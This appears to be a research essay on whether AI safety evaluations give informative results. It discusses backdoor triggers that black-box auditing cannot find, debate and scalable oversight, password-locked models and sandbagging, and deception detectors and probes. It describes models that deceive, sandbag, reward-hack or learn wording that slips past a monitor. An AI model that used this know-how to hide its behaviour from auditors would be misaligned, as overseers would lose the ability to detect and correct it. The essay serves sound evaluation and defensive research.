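An auditing method's failure is less informative if planting the hidden behaviour has damaged the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined this possibility in *How to train your model organism*, using 80 model organisms from an existing collection called Pando. Each has a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original developers had trained these models to answer with a single word, and when someone asks one of the car-buying models to explain a decision, it gives no explanation. An auditor who relies on asking is therefore almost certain to fail, even if asking might be useful with an intact model.

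Wang's team retrained the organisms with DPO on the same hidden rules, which brought their general abilities closer to the original model's. The logit lens tended to improve most at recovering the rule where those abilities improved most. Among 19 organisms from the *Lottery*, the logit lens likewise did better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). These are only correlations, and their direction varied. In the team's own medical organisms, better-preserved models revealed more of the planted bias when it was racial but less when it concerned gender.

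The study also complicates the advice about unrelated data. Mixing in general chat data made the medical organisms' written reasoning less like the original model's in all six comparisons, partly because the organisms picked up the formatting of the added chats. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend against it unless there is some other reason to do it. Their organisms had almost no readable trace to begin with, so mixing had nothing to fix, and Minder's advice could still be right for organisms made from thousands of similar documents. As an alternative, they move the finished organism's weights part of the way back toward the original:

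new weights = (1 − q) · original weights + q · organism's weights

With q at 0.8, one organism kept its planted bias about patients' age at full strength while its medical accuracy and reasoning moved closer to the original model's.

### Would a misaligned model carry the same marks?

Critics of narrowly trained model organisms assume that real misbehaviour would be less conspicuous. Cloud and Slocum share this worry but also give reasons to doubt it. Customers of AI companies do fine-tune models on narrow data and deploy them, and the companies' own later training stages are much narrower than the first. A model that schemes against its developers might also think about scheming in unrelated conversations, in which case the conspicuous organisms would be the realistic ones. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* argues for building more natural organisms, but nobody has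 a confirmed example of a naturally scheming model to compare them with.

The *Lottery* is inconclusive because its models are tiny by current standards and a preference for Italian food is a poor proxy for sabotage. Even its most realistic method changed only one late stage of training. Szablewski's team expects that quirks from earlier stages would be even harder to detect, but did not test this.

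A benchmark can include many kinds of organism and report the results for each. A tool that finds the same quirk whichever training method planted it can't be relying on traces specific to one method. The students of DPO-trained organisms are an easy place to start. Activation oracles identified the students' quirks only 5.6% of the time, so a new tool that found most of them would be hard to dismiss.

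## Comparisons in which one side lacks the deciding information

Auditing tools that subtract an original model's activations do well partly because the benchmark provides the original model. Some benchmarks go further and withhold the deciding information from one side of the comparison. That side is bound to do badly, and one can calculate in advance how badly.

### The ceiling on every detector

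Suppose a detector sees one answer from a language model and must decide whether the model has a hidden behaviour. However the detector works, it flags some possible answers and not others. Call the flagged set A, and let P and Q be the distributions of answers from models with and without the behaviour. The true-positive rate (TPR) is then P(A), the false-positive rate (FPR) is Q(A), and

TPR − FPR = P(A) − Q(A) ≤ TV(P, Q)

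TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of answers. The flagged set is one such set, so the difference between its two probabilities can't exceed TV. A randomized detector averages over several flagged sets, so the limit applies to it too. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses the same bound to limit how well privacy attacks on generative models can work.

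Here is an example with three kinds of answer:

| Answer | Model with the behaviour | Model without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | 30% | 20% |
| Hedged answer | 30% | 30% |
| Direct answer | 40% | 50% |

A detector that flags refusals catches 30% of the models with the behaviour and wrongly flags 20% of the others. No rule can achieve a larger difference between these rates, because the total variation distance (TV) between the two groups' responses is 0.1. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives a corresponding upper limit on the AUROC of 1/2 + TV − TV²/2, which is 0.595 here. A larger detector, or one with more training data, has the same limits.

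More answers from the same model make detection easier if P and Q differ. If δ is the distance between P and Q for one answer, the distance for n independent answers is at least 1 − 2exp(−nδ²/2). With δ at 0.1 and 1,000 answers, this lower bound is 0.987, so detection can be almost perfect. But if P and Q are identical, the distance is zero for any number of answers. Every detector that sees only the answers then performs at chance, and its verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1.

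Whether a benchmark guarantees that a detector will fail depends on the information the detector receives. Two models can produce identical text from different activations, so a guarantee that black-box methods fail may not apply to white-box methods, which can use the activations. Similarly, if training photographs fit two labelling rules equally well, a method cannot learn from them alone which rule is intended, and a lie detector given only text cannot distinguish lies from honest mistakes that look the same.

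### A million guesses at a trigger

Suppose a model behaves exactly like a harmless one unless the prompt contains a secret string, which an attacker picked at random from 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possibilities. An auditor tries a million different strings at random. The chance of hitting the trigger is

1,000,000 / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0000009

or about one in a million. If the auditor misses, the answers have exactly the distribution that a harmless model's answers would have. The total variation distance between the two complete sets of answers is therefore at most one in a million, and so is the advantage of any detector that reads them. For an even chance of finding the trigger, the auditor would need about 550 billion tries, which would take 17 years at 1,000 prompts a second.

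Choosing each prompt based on earlier answers wouldn't help, because a miss only rules out one string. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves more general versions of this result. Black-box testing stays unreliable if the expected number of tests that land in the dangerous context is small. White-box probing can get around this barrier, but not always. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) uses a cryptographic technique for scrambling programs to show that, if the attacker can choose from a rich enough class of functions, no efficient defender can reliably recognise the trigger.

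Real triggers may be much easier to find than a random string. The year 2024, which triggered the sleeper agents, is an obvious guess. A model may also reproduce a trigger it memorised in training, and one existing scanner relies on this by letting the suspect model generate text freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The paper's scoring method ranked the text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers.

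A better method could still exploit a weak signal like this. But if a benchmark's triggers are random strings and its models are otherwise indistinguishable from harmless ones, all black-box searches will score close to zero, and their ranking will be noise.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Withholding information from the baseline can also make a method look good. This has happened in several experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In debate, proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks one.

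Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on two-answer questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, and software marked which quotes were genuine, but the judge never saw the story. The main alternative was consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask it questions.

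| What the judge had | Language-model judges | Human judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the question and answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The model judge working alone could not read the story and had almost nothing to go on, so it was nearly guaranteed to score close to the 50% expected from guessing, however good or bad debate might be. Debate raised the score by 28 points, which shows that it gave the judge some of the story's information. This does not show that debate would help a judge who already had the story. A model judge that could read the story scored about 92%.

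Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, separated the two effects by running debates with and without hidden information. The nine tasks had 128 questions each. In three "extractive" tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. Five "closed" tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, had no article, and one task combined text with images that both the debaters and the judge could see. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and four models of varying strength judged. The next table compares debate with the same judge answering alone, without the article.

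| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Closed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Debate worse |

On the extractive tasks, every judge did best when given the article, so debate's clear advantage over direct answering depended on withholding it. On the closed tasks, the two middle rows are the most relevant to oversight, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself. In those rows, debate helped a little or not at all. Khan's team had also found no benefit when GPT-4 debated ordinary exam questions in front of the weaker Claude 2.

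Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) explain that the result just means that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

They also describe an imaginary protocol in which the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models usually choose correctly on easy questions, so this protocol would get a high accuracy while providing no oversight at all. Their alternative metric is the agent score difference:

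ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after an AI has argued for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives both answers a probability of 1, so the score is zero. The metric therefore measures whether the protocol rewards an AI for telling the truth, as a training signal should.

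Kenton's team also ran a more informative comparison, in which the AI chose which side to argue. When it chose the wrong answer, judges were much more likely to notice the error if an opponent argued back than if the AI was the only adviser. The AI saw the same material in both cases, so hidden information can't explain the difference. When the AI chose correctly, judges were somewhat less accurate with an opponent than without one.

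### Debates in which the judge sees everything

Most newer studies no longer use a hidden article. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) showed the judge both the problem and a stronger model's proposed solution. The judge decided whether the solution was right after hearing either from only the model that wrote it or from both that model and a critic, which was free to agree. On three of five pairings of debater and judge, the critic raised the judge's score by 14–16 points under the main prompts, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. On the other two, it made no significant difference.

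Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The critic still has an advantage in these cases, but in ability rather than information. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

Debate may help people more than models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 participants on little-known scientific and technological topics, in which the debaters had no hidden documents. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve with consultancy. Random guessing would have given 50%, so part of the rise may come from people losing confidence in a false belief without finding the right answer.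 Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

These experiments measure how much a debate helps a judge reach a verdict, whereas debate was originally proposed as a way to train AI systems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. This judge saw the problem and the solution throughout. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's peak accuracy on new problems from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training against the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

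This is better evidence for debate than any result with a hidden article, because the result could easily have been the opposite. In early runs without a word limit, the critic learned to win nearly every time by writing at length, so the team had to limit its critiques to 150 words or fewer.

### Abilities locked behind a password

A similar problem arises in capability elicitation, the attempt to find out everything a model can do. A model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on a test of dangerous skills. To create cases with a known answer, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contains a password. Without the password, they imitate a much weaker model. For programming, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model imitated the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter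 model.

Simple prompting without the password is therefore bound to get poor answers, and this result doesn't show how well prompting works on unlocked models. A cleverly worded prompt might still get around the lock. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to prevent this, and they describe their models as a poor fit for testing prompting methods. The password does provide a positive control, because the model's score with it shows what an elicitation method should be able to recover.

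They tested fine-tuning methods that did not use the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, required a few hundred demonstrations. These numbers are a finding because the construction did not determine them. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out an ability that was already there. Demonstrations from one subject also unlocked performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

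Poor demonstrations were less effective. With demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama but often scored far lower than they did with the password. In code critiques, where the model explains what is wrong with a program, even good demonstrations left a large gap.

The team also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers it generates itself. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and critiques but did worse in mathematics, where the imitated model was so bad that the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward. In an extreme version, the locked model produced random tokens and reinforcement learning achieved nothing. This failure was practically guaranteed because there were no correct answers to reward.

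Success on these password-locked models doesn't show that fine-tuning would also expose a model that sandbags for its own reasons. A password is a simple switch, and the hidden skill is easy to recover because the team had just trained it. In a small artificial task, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that sandbag because of goals they developed in training.

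*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that success on an easy model organism shows that the organism is weak rather than that the method is strong. It therefore adds training stages that make its organisms resist prompting and further fine-tuning. The organisms must also keep the hidden ability, because otherwise no method could recover it.

### When the real supervisor also lacks the information

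There is good reason to withhold the deciding information from one side if deployment has the same asymmetry, because removing the gap would make the benchmark less relevant. A company that checks a model for backdoors won't know the trigger, and a person who supervises a very capable AI won't know everything it knows. Khan and colleagues also hide the story from the judge for a practical reason, since a judge with the same information as the debaters can ignore the debate and answer from its own knowledge.

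I think this justifies withholding the information from the judge, but it doesn't justify comparing debate with a judge who gets no help. That comparison mostly shows how much the missing information matters. We would need to compare debate with other ways of supplying the same information to learn whether it is a good way to do so.

Khan's team made some comparisons of this kind, in which all the advisers had read the story and debates and consultancies had the same limit on total length. When the team selected the most persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. These opposite results are informative because both kinds of adviser had the same access to the story. The team also varied what debaters could present to a model judge. The judge did best when it saw only quotes from the story, worse when it saw quotes with arguments, and worst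 when it saw only arguments. In that experiment, the quotes were the useful part of the debate, and the arguments made it easier to defend the wrong answer.

How widely the defence applies also depends on what real supervisors will lack. Kenton's 2024 paper points out that future AI systems will probably surpass people in reasoning and knowledge as well as in access to documents. Software can check that a sentence appears in a story, but it can't check a step in an argument that the judge can't follow. The hidden-article results therefore apply best to cases where an AI can quote its evidence from a source the judge trusts.

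For backdoors and locked abilities, competing methods have equal access when they all get the same number of prompts or demonstrations and none gets the secret. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) meets the second condition. Its method needs to compare a sandbagging model with an honest one, and the easiest way to get honest answers from a password-locked model would be to enter the password. But an evaluator who knew the password would not need the method, so the paper instead supplies the opening words of the model's response, which recovers part of the hidden ability.

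## Deception tests that take their labels from the prompt or the written reasoning

Researchers who lock an ability behind a password know exactly what they have hidden, but those who test deception detectors rarely know for certain whether a model was being deceptive. A deception detector is a method for predicting when an AI system is deceiving someone. It might be a probe on the system's activations, a second model that reads the transcript, or a follow-up question such as "did you just lie?". Measuring its accuracy requires some transcripts that are definitely deceptive and some that are definitely honest. Whether a transcript is deceptive depends on what the model believed and what it was trying to do, which nobody can simply look up.

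Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field doesn't yet have the examples it needs. They focus on strategic deception, which means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. This definition excludes mistakes and fiction.

Beliefs and intentions are hard to observe, so researchers usually label transcripts by something easier to see. The choice of label can determine which detector scores highest.

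| What makes a transcript count as deceptive | Detector that must do well | Likely labelling errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prompt told the model to play a liar | One that recognises such instructions | Fiction counts as deception |
| The written reasoning mentions deceiving someone | One that reads the reasoning | Unwritten deception counts as honesty |
| A judge model calls it deceptive | The same judge model | The judge's mistakes count as the truth |

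If the honest examples in the first row are ordinary conversations, a detector of role-play instructions scores 100%, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

### From reflex to strategy

Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. The lowest level is passive deception, as when a stick insect misleads predators with the shape of its body and can't stop doing so. The next level is conditioned deception, a response to some cue. An opossum plays dead by instinct, and a dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden to play. The highest level, and the only strategic one, is complex deception, where the deceiver acts because of the effect on someone else's mind. A poker player who bluffs would play differently if the opponent seemed certain to call.

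The same behaviour can come from a habit or from a plan. One way to tell which is to change what the target believes and see whether the behaviour changes. A dog that keeps whining at a plainly sceptical owner is probably acting from habit. The same is probably true of a language model that researchers fine-tune to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, and Smith and colleagues suggest it may be true of sleeper agents.

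Smith and colleagues' least obvious example is a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, and the monitor missed this. The model may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may have acquired a reflex of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues would guess it was a reflex because the training was so narrow, but they think only further experiments could settle the question.

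A reflex and a plan may have little in common inside the network, so a sound detector of strategic deception could miss every reflex in a benchmark's test set and score very badly. A detector of one particular habit could score very well on the same test set.

### MASK and the secret service agent

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents about 1,500 examples that test whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Each example starts from a checkable proposition, such as "the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%". A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false about it, and separate neutral questions establish what the model believes. MASK counts the answer under pressure as a lie if it contradicts a belief the model states consistently. The main metric, P(Lie), is the share of examples on which a model lies. Among ten leading models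 of early 2025, it ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2.

This design separates lying from ignorance, which many earlier tests of "honesty" did not. It is weaker at establishing intent. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement the speaker wants someone to believe, but they don't check each response for this intent, because it is "built into the fabric of the examples". They also tried to leave out obvious role-play.

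Smith's team doubt that they succeeded. In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified material under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply opens with "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight" and, between further stage directions, assures the President that everything is fine. MASK would count this as dishonest, but Gemini seems to have treated the prompt as a writing exercise, and an actor who speaks false lines isn't deceiving the audience. The prompt comes from a part of MASK where the prompts supply the relevant facts. As *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes, this part has no questions to check what the model believes, so the label depends on the assumption that the model believed the story.

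To test that assumption, Smith's team asked several Google models whether they would be likely to meet such system prompts in real use. All except Gemma 3 27B rated most parts of MASK as much less plausible than a control set of prompts from real developers. When asked to guess the prompt writer's job, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered AI safety researcher for MASK but seldom for the control set. The questions themselves may have led a model to notice that a prompt was artificial, so the answers are only suggestive evidence that it had noticed this when replying to the prompt.

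To check MASK's labels, Ren and colleagues followed up GPT-4o's answers with a question designed to remove the pressure to lie. The model's admissions and denials matched the labels in 83.6% of cases. This is good evidence that the model could tell which of its statements were false, but much weaker evidence of deception, since an actor would also admit after the show that the lines were untrue.

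The best defence of MASK is that it was built to measure a model's tendency to lie, not to label single answers. Smith and colleagues largely accept this, because differences between models should still show up when some labels are wrong. But this assumes that the errors affect all models about equally. If Gemma responds to the prompts as real and Gemini responds to them as fiction, a difference in P(Lie) may partly reflect how readily each model role-plays. The same doubt applies to MASK's best-known finding, that models trained with more computing power had lower honesty scores (a rank correlation of −0.60), because larger models may simply be better at recognising a fictional prompt.

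The problem is bigger for anyone who uses the individual labels to test a detector. In another prompt, church staff know about a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks whether they are aware of any rodents. The model says yes but invents reassuring details, such as the rodents staying well away from the sanctuary. MASK labels this honest because its proposition covers only whether the staff know. A judge model that read the whole transcript called it deceptive, and Smith's team often agreed with the judge in such cases. Using the judge's verdicts as labels would fix this example, but the judge would then score 100% by definition, so no probe could beat it.

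### Lying, obeying or believing

In a widely used scenario from Scheurer and colleagues, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha at an investment firm. It receives an insider tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information. This scenario is better than ordering the model to lie, because the model can refuse the trade or confess. But the prompt gives the model an elaborate persona, and the manager is a character in the same story. Smith and colleagues can't tell whether the model is deceiving an overseer or writing a scene in which Alpha does.

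A second scenario relies on models' training to refuse harmful requests. The user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. A model that knows the answer but picks a wrong letter appears to be lying to prevent harm. Gemma 3 27B often picked a wrong letter, then ignored the one-letter rule and explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that wanted to fool the user would be unlikely to reveal this. Gemma may have been looking for a compromise between refusing and obeying the format, or it may have meant to deceive but been unable to suppress its usual disclaimer. The dataset's creators have since made the prompts less heavy-handed.

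This dataset's answer key also seems to contain errors. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, had a model without refusal training check the key for one version of the dataset. The checker disagreed with the key on 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies. Errors in the key would be more common among the "lies", because a model that switches from a wrongly keyed answer to the true one is marked as lying.

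The last case looks like an ideal test for probes. Smith's team told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. When Gemini then says it is Qwen, the statement is false, but nothing in the text indicates this, so text-only detectors would probably fail. A probe that succeeded would seem to have found information that is only in the activations.

However, Gemini may have believed the prompt. After a typical MASK conversation, the message "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. After the prompt "You are Qwen", it kept saying it was Qwen, and only strong contrary evidence or prompts resembling jailbreaks changed its answer. When the prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", the same message made it identify itself as Gemini, which suggests that it was not just obeying its system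 prompt very faithfully. If "You are Qwen" changed the model's belief, its false answer was honest, and the benchmark would wrongly penalize a probe that did not flag it as deceptive.

### What probes learn from instructions to lie

The best-known deception probes come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, which Chughtai co-authored. According to Cooney and colleagues, the team paired simple factual statements with system prompts that encouraged either honesty or deception, then trained a linear classifier on the resulting activations. They scored each reply by averaging the classifier's output over the reply's tokens. They set the threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests and reported that the probe then caught at least 96% of deceptive replies.

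Cooney's team found that the released code set the threshold from single tokens when it should have used whole replies. Correcting this lowered the share of deceptive replies caught on the role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%, still far above the 1% expected on ordinary replies. But ordinary requests rarely ask the model to play a role, so a role-play probe could do as well as a deception probe on this comparison.

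*Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, ran the missing negative control by applying these probes to replies that contain false or deceptive-sounding statements without any intent to mislead. In these replies, the model was being sarcastic, playing a game in which the user asks only for wrong answers, speaking as a medieval peasant, rehearsing a deceptive line as an actor, or translating one. The probes often flagged these replies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompts used to train them explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, more than the choice of layer or training data did. This is what you would expect if probes learn a lot from the wording of the instruction.

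von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built a control directly into their data. They collected 8,916 replies from three models, half given as a helpful assistant and half as one of 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. In this form, the system prompt alone predicts every label. The team therefore also placed the true and false answers after the same persona prompt, so that a detector of prompts can do no better than chance. Many of the eight existing probes they tested then failed.

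To find out what the probes were tracking, they built three further tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model must add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so a probe that detects obedience will score the wrong one higher. Another test sets truth against how likely the model is to produce the answer, and the third sets it against what the model's persona privately believes. Every existing probe failed at least one test.

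The team's own probe passed all three tests and separated true from false answers best. Its training data included correct and incorrect answers that conflict with instructions, so its success on the bracket test is less surprising than its other results. The team also settles the role-play question by definition, counting any statement that contradicts the default assistant's belief as a lie, even if the flat-earther persona would sincerely assert it. That definition makes sense for protecting users from false information, but a probe that fails the role-play test might still detect intent reasonably well.

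### Labels from the chain of thought

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. There is little doubt about the label if the reasoning includes a sentence like "I should hide this from the user", but transcripts without one are harder to label.

Suppose 100 of 200 transcripts are deceptive, and in 60 of those the model wrote about its deception in its reasoning. Labels taken from the reasoning would mark these 60 as deceptive and the other 140 as honest. A judge that reads the reasoning could match every label while missing 40 deceptive transcripts. A perfect deception detector would flag all 100, so 40 of the 140 transcripts labeled honest, or 29%, would be counted as false alarms.

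*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) labels replies using a judge that looks for deceptive plans in the reasoning or a deliberate contradiction between the reasoning and the answer. If the judge finds neither, it returns "none". Under the judge's instructions, "none" means only that there is insufficient evidence of deception, but the analysis codes it as 0, the value for non-deceptive replies.

Smith and colleagues think such labels are sound for 2025 models, which struggled to carry out complicated deception without writing it down. They expect the labels to become less reliable as models become able to do more within a single step, or learn that written plans get them caught.

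Cooney's team openly accepted the drawback because they wanted stronger evidence of belief. They trained 13 model organisms to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman, and to deny it when asked. They kept only the replies in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They also checked that the belief affected other behaviour. One model used the feminine form *allée* when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French. This is much better evidence of a belief than a false statement alone, because a reflex to deny knowing the user's gender would not affect French grammar.

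The table compares three detectors on models prompted to lie and on these organisms. The follow-up probe uses the model's activations as it answers whether it lied. The unrelated-questions method uses the probabilities of yes and no on 50 unrelated questions. The figures are medians, and chance is 0.5 for both measures.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained organisms |
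| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A judge that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms. Cooney and colleagues say that their selection favours such a judge "by construction", because they had removed the replies whose reasoning did not reveal whether they were deceptive. This is adversarial filtering in reverse, since it selects items that a reader of the reasoning can get right. The judge's lead is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a model whose reasoning does not reveal its plans.

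The probes' drops in performance are more informative, since the selection did not obviously disadvantage them. The first probe still ranked many lies above honest answers (AUROC 0.75), so part of its drop is due to a badly placed threshold. Training is not the only cause either. When the team only prompted an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, the first probe and the unrelated-questions method were already near chance, while the follow-up probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85.

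### Known falsehoods as an easier target

Many researchers have responded by looking for known falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false, instead of intent to deceive. These are far easier to produce than strategic deception. Smith and colleagues call the approach promising but note that it still requires knowing what the model believes. A fine-tuned model may state a falsehood automatically, a prompt may change the model's belief, and it isn't clear whether a line of fiction should count as false.

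The training data in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this. In most of its 163,016 transcripts, the conversation itself establishes the truth. For example, the assistant gives a false answer and then replies "yes" when asked whether it answered accurately. The label doesn't depend on which model is speaking, and the same final "yes" is honest in some transcripts and false in others.

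They then tested probes trained on this data in cases where the text can't supply the answer. Two model organisms deny having the same hidden goal, and only one of them has it. With the reasoning removed, a text-only detector can't beat chance, because of the total-variation bound. A probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight organisms, most of which came from Cooney's study.

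This is the strongest result so far for probes on hidden beliefs, but it has two weaknesses. First, the team again used a reader of the reasoning to decide which lies and honest denials to keep. Second, a simpler method, comparing the probabilities the model gives to admitting and denying a lie, did as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908. The activations may therefore add little to the information in the model's output probabilities.

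The probe did worst on a model organism that deliberately underperforms at mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this model doesn't really believe it has the goal. If every failure of a probe counted as a labelling mistake, no test could show that the probe was bad, but the researchers did look for independent evidence. When the conversation included an example of the model underperforming, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

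Another option is to test on falsehoods that nobody planted for an experiment. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models that make false statements about politically sensitive subjects. On 90 of its questions, Hollinsworth's probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. The probes could not have relied on an instruction to lie, because there was none. The labels came from a judge without the censorship, so they are reliable about which answers are false but less reliable about which ones the model knew to be false.

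A falsehood detector also misses deception by true statements. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a game character that deceives players, and 95.8% of its deception relied on misdirection rather than fabrication. Even a perfect falsehood detector could miss nearly all of this character's deception, though one designed character can't show how common such deception is in general.

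### Will simple settings generalise?

These problems might not matter if a detector trained on crude lies also caught sophisticated ones. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings, including flattery, feigned inability and false accounts of the model's own reasoning, and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but reached only 0.70–0.75 on other kinds. Training on one kind of feigned inability helped with another, which suggests that the detectors had learned what each setting looks like.

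Faulty labels may partly explain the detectors' failure. A judge model with full information about each case changed about a quarter of them. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some of their "lies" were reflexes or changed beliefs, the same problems that Smith and colleagues had described. If so, the cases labeled as lies had no common feature for the detectors to find.

*Telling FIBS* reports more encouraging results. Its probes also worked on agents that carried out hidden tasks while using software tools. In one set of scenarios they reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The labels depended on whether the agent had begun the hidden task, not just on the experimenters' instruction to pursue it. Steps before the agent began counted as negatives, so a probe that merely detected the instruction, which was already present, would have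 raised false alarms on them. Performance was still improving at the largest amount of training data, about 153,000 examples.

Smith's team did not claim that detectors would fail to generalise to strategic deception, but objected that nobody can check this without confirmed examples of strategic deception. Agents that follow an instruction to hide something are not clearly such examples. Even a detector that worked perfectly could therefore give a developer too little reason to halt a deployment based on its output.

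They suggest a test that needs no labels for individual statements, in which two equally matched models play a game where lying sometimes helps a player win, and only one of them gets the detector. If the detector works, that player should win more than half the time. The game would need some care because a "lie detector" could win without detecting lies. In Werewolf, for example, some players secretly belong to the hostile side and do most of the lying, so the detector could win by recognising who is a werewolf. Testing the same detector on variations of the game and on related games would help to reveal this.

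## How to tell an informative result from a guaranteed one

All eight cases so far raise the same question: which methods would have got this score anyway?

| Case | Design choice | Class affected | Forced outcome | Check that exposed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image defences | The attack follows a gradient that the defence hides | Defences with hidden gradients | Success | Attacks adapted to each defence |
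| Filtered questions | Designers keep the items that one model gets wrong | That model and its close relatives | Failure | Tests on unselected items |
| Misleading cues | The cue reverses in the test, or goes on working | Ordinary training | Failure if it reverses, success if it works | Calculating the best possible score on each split |
| Interpretability scores | The explanation can bend to fit any network | Very flexible explanations | Success | Untrained networks |
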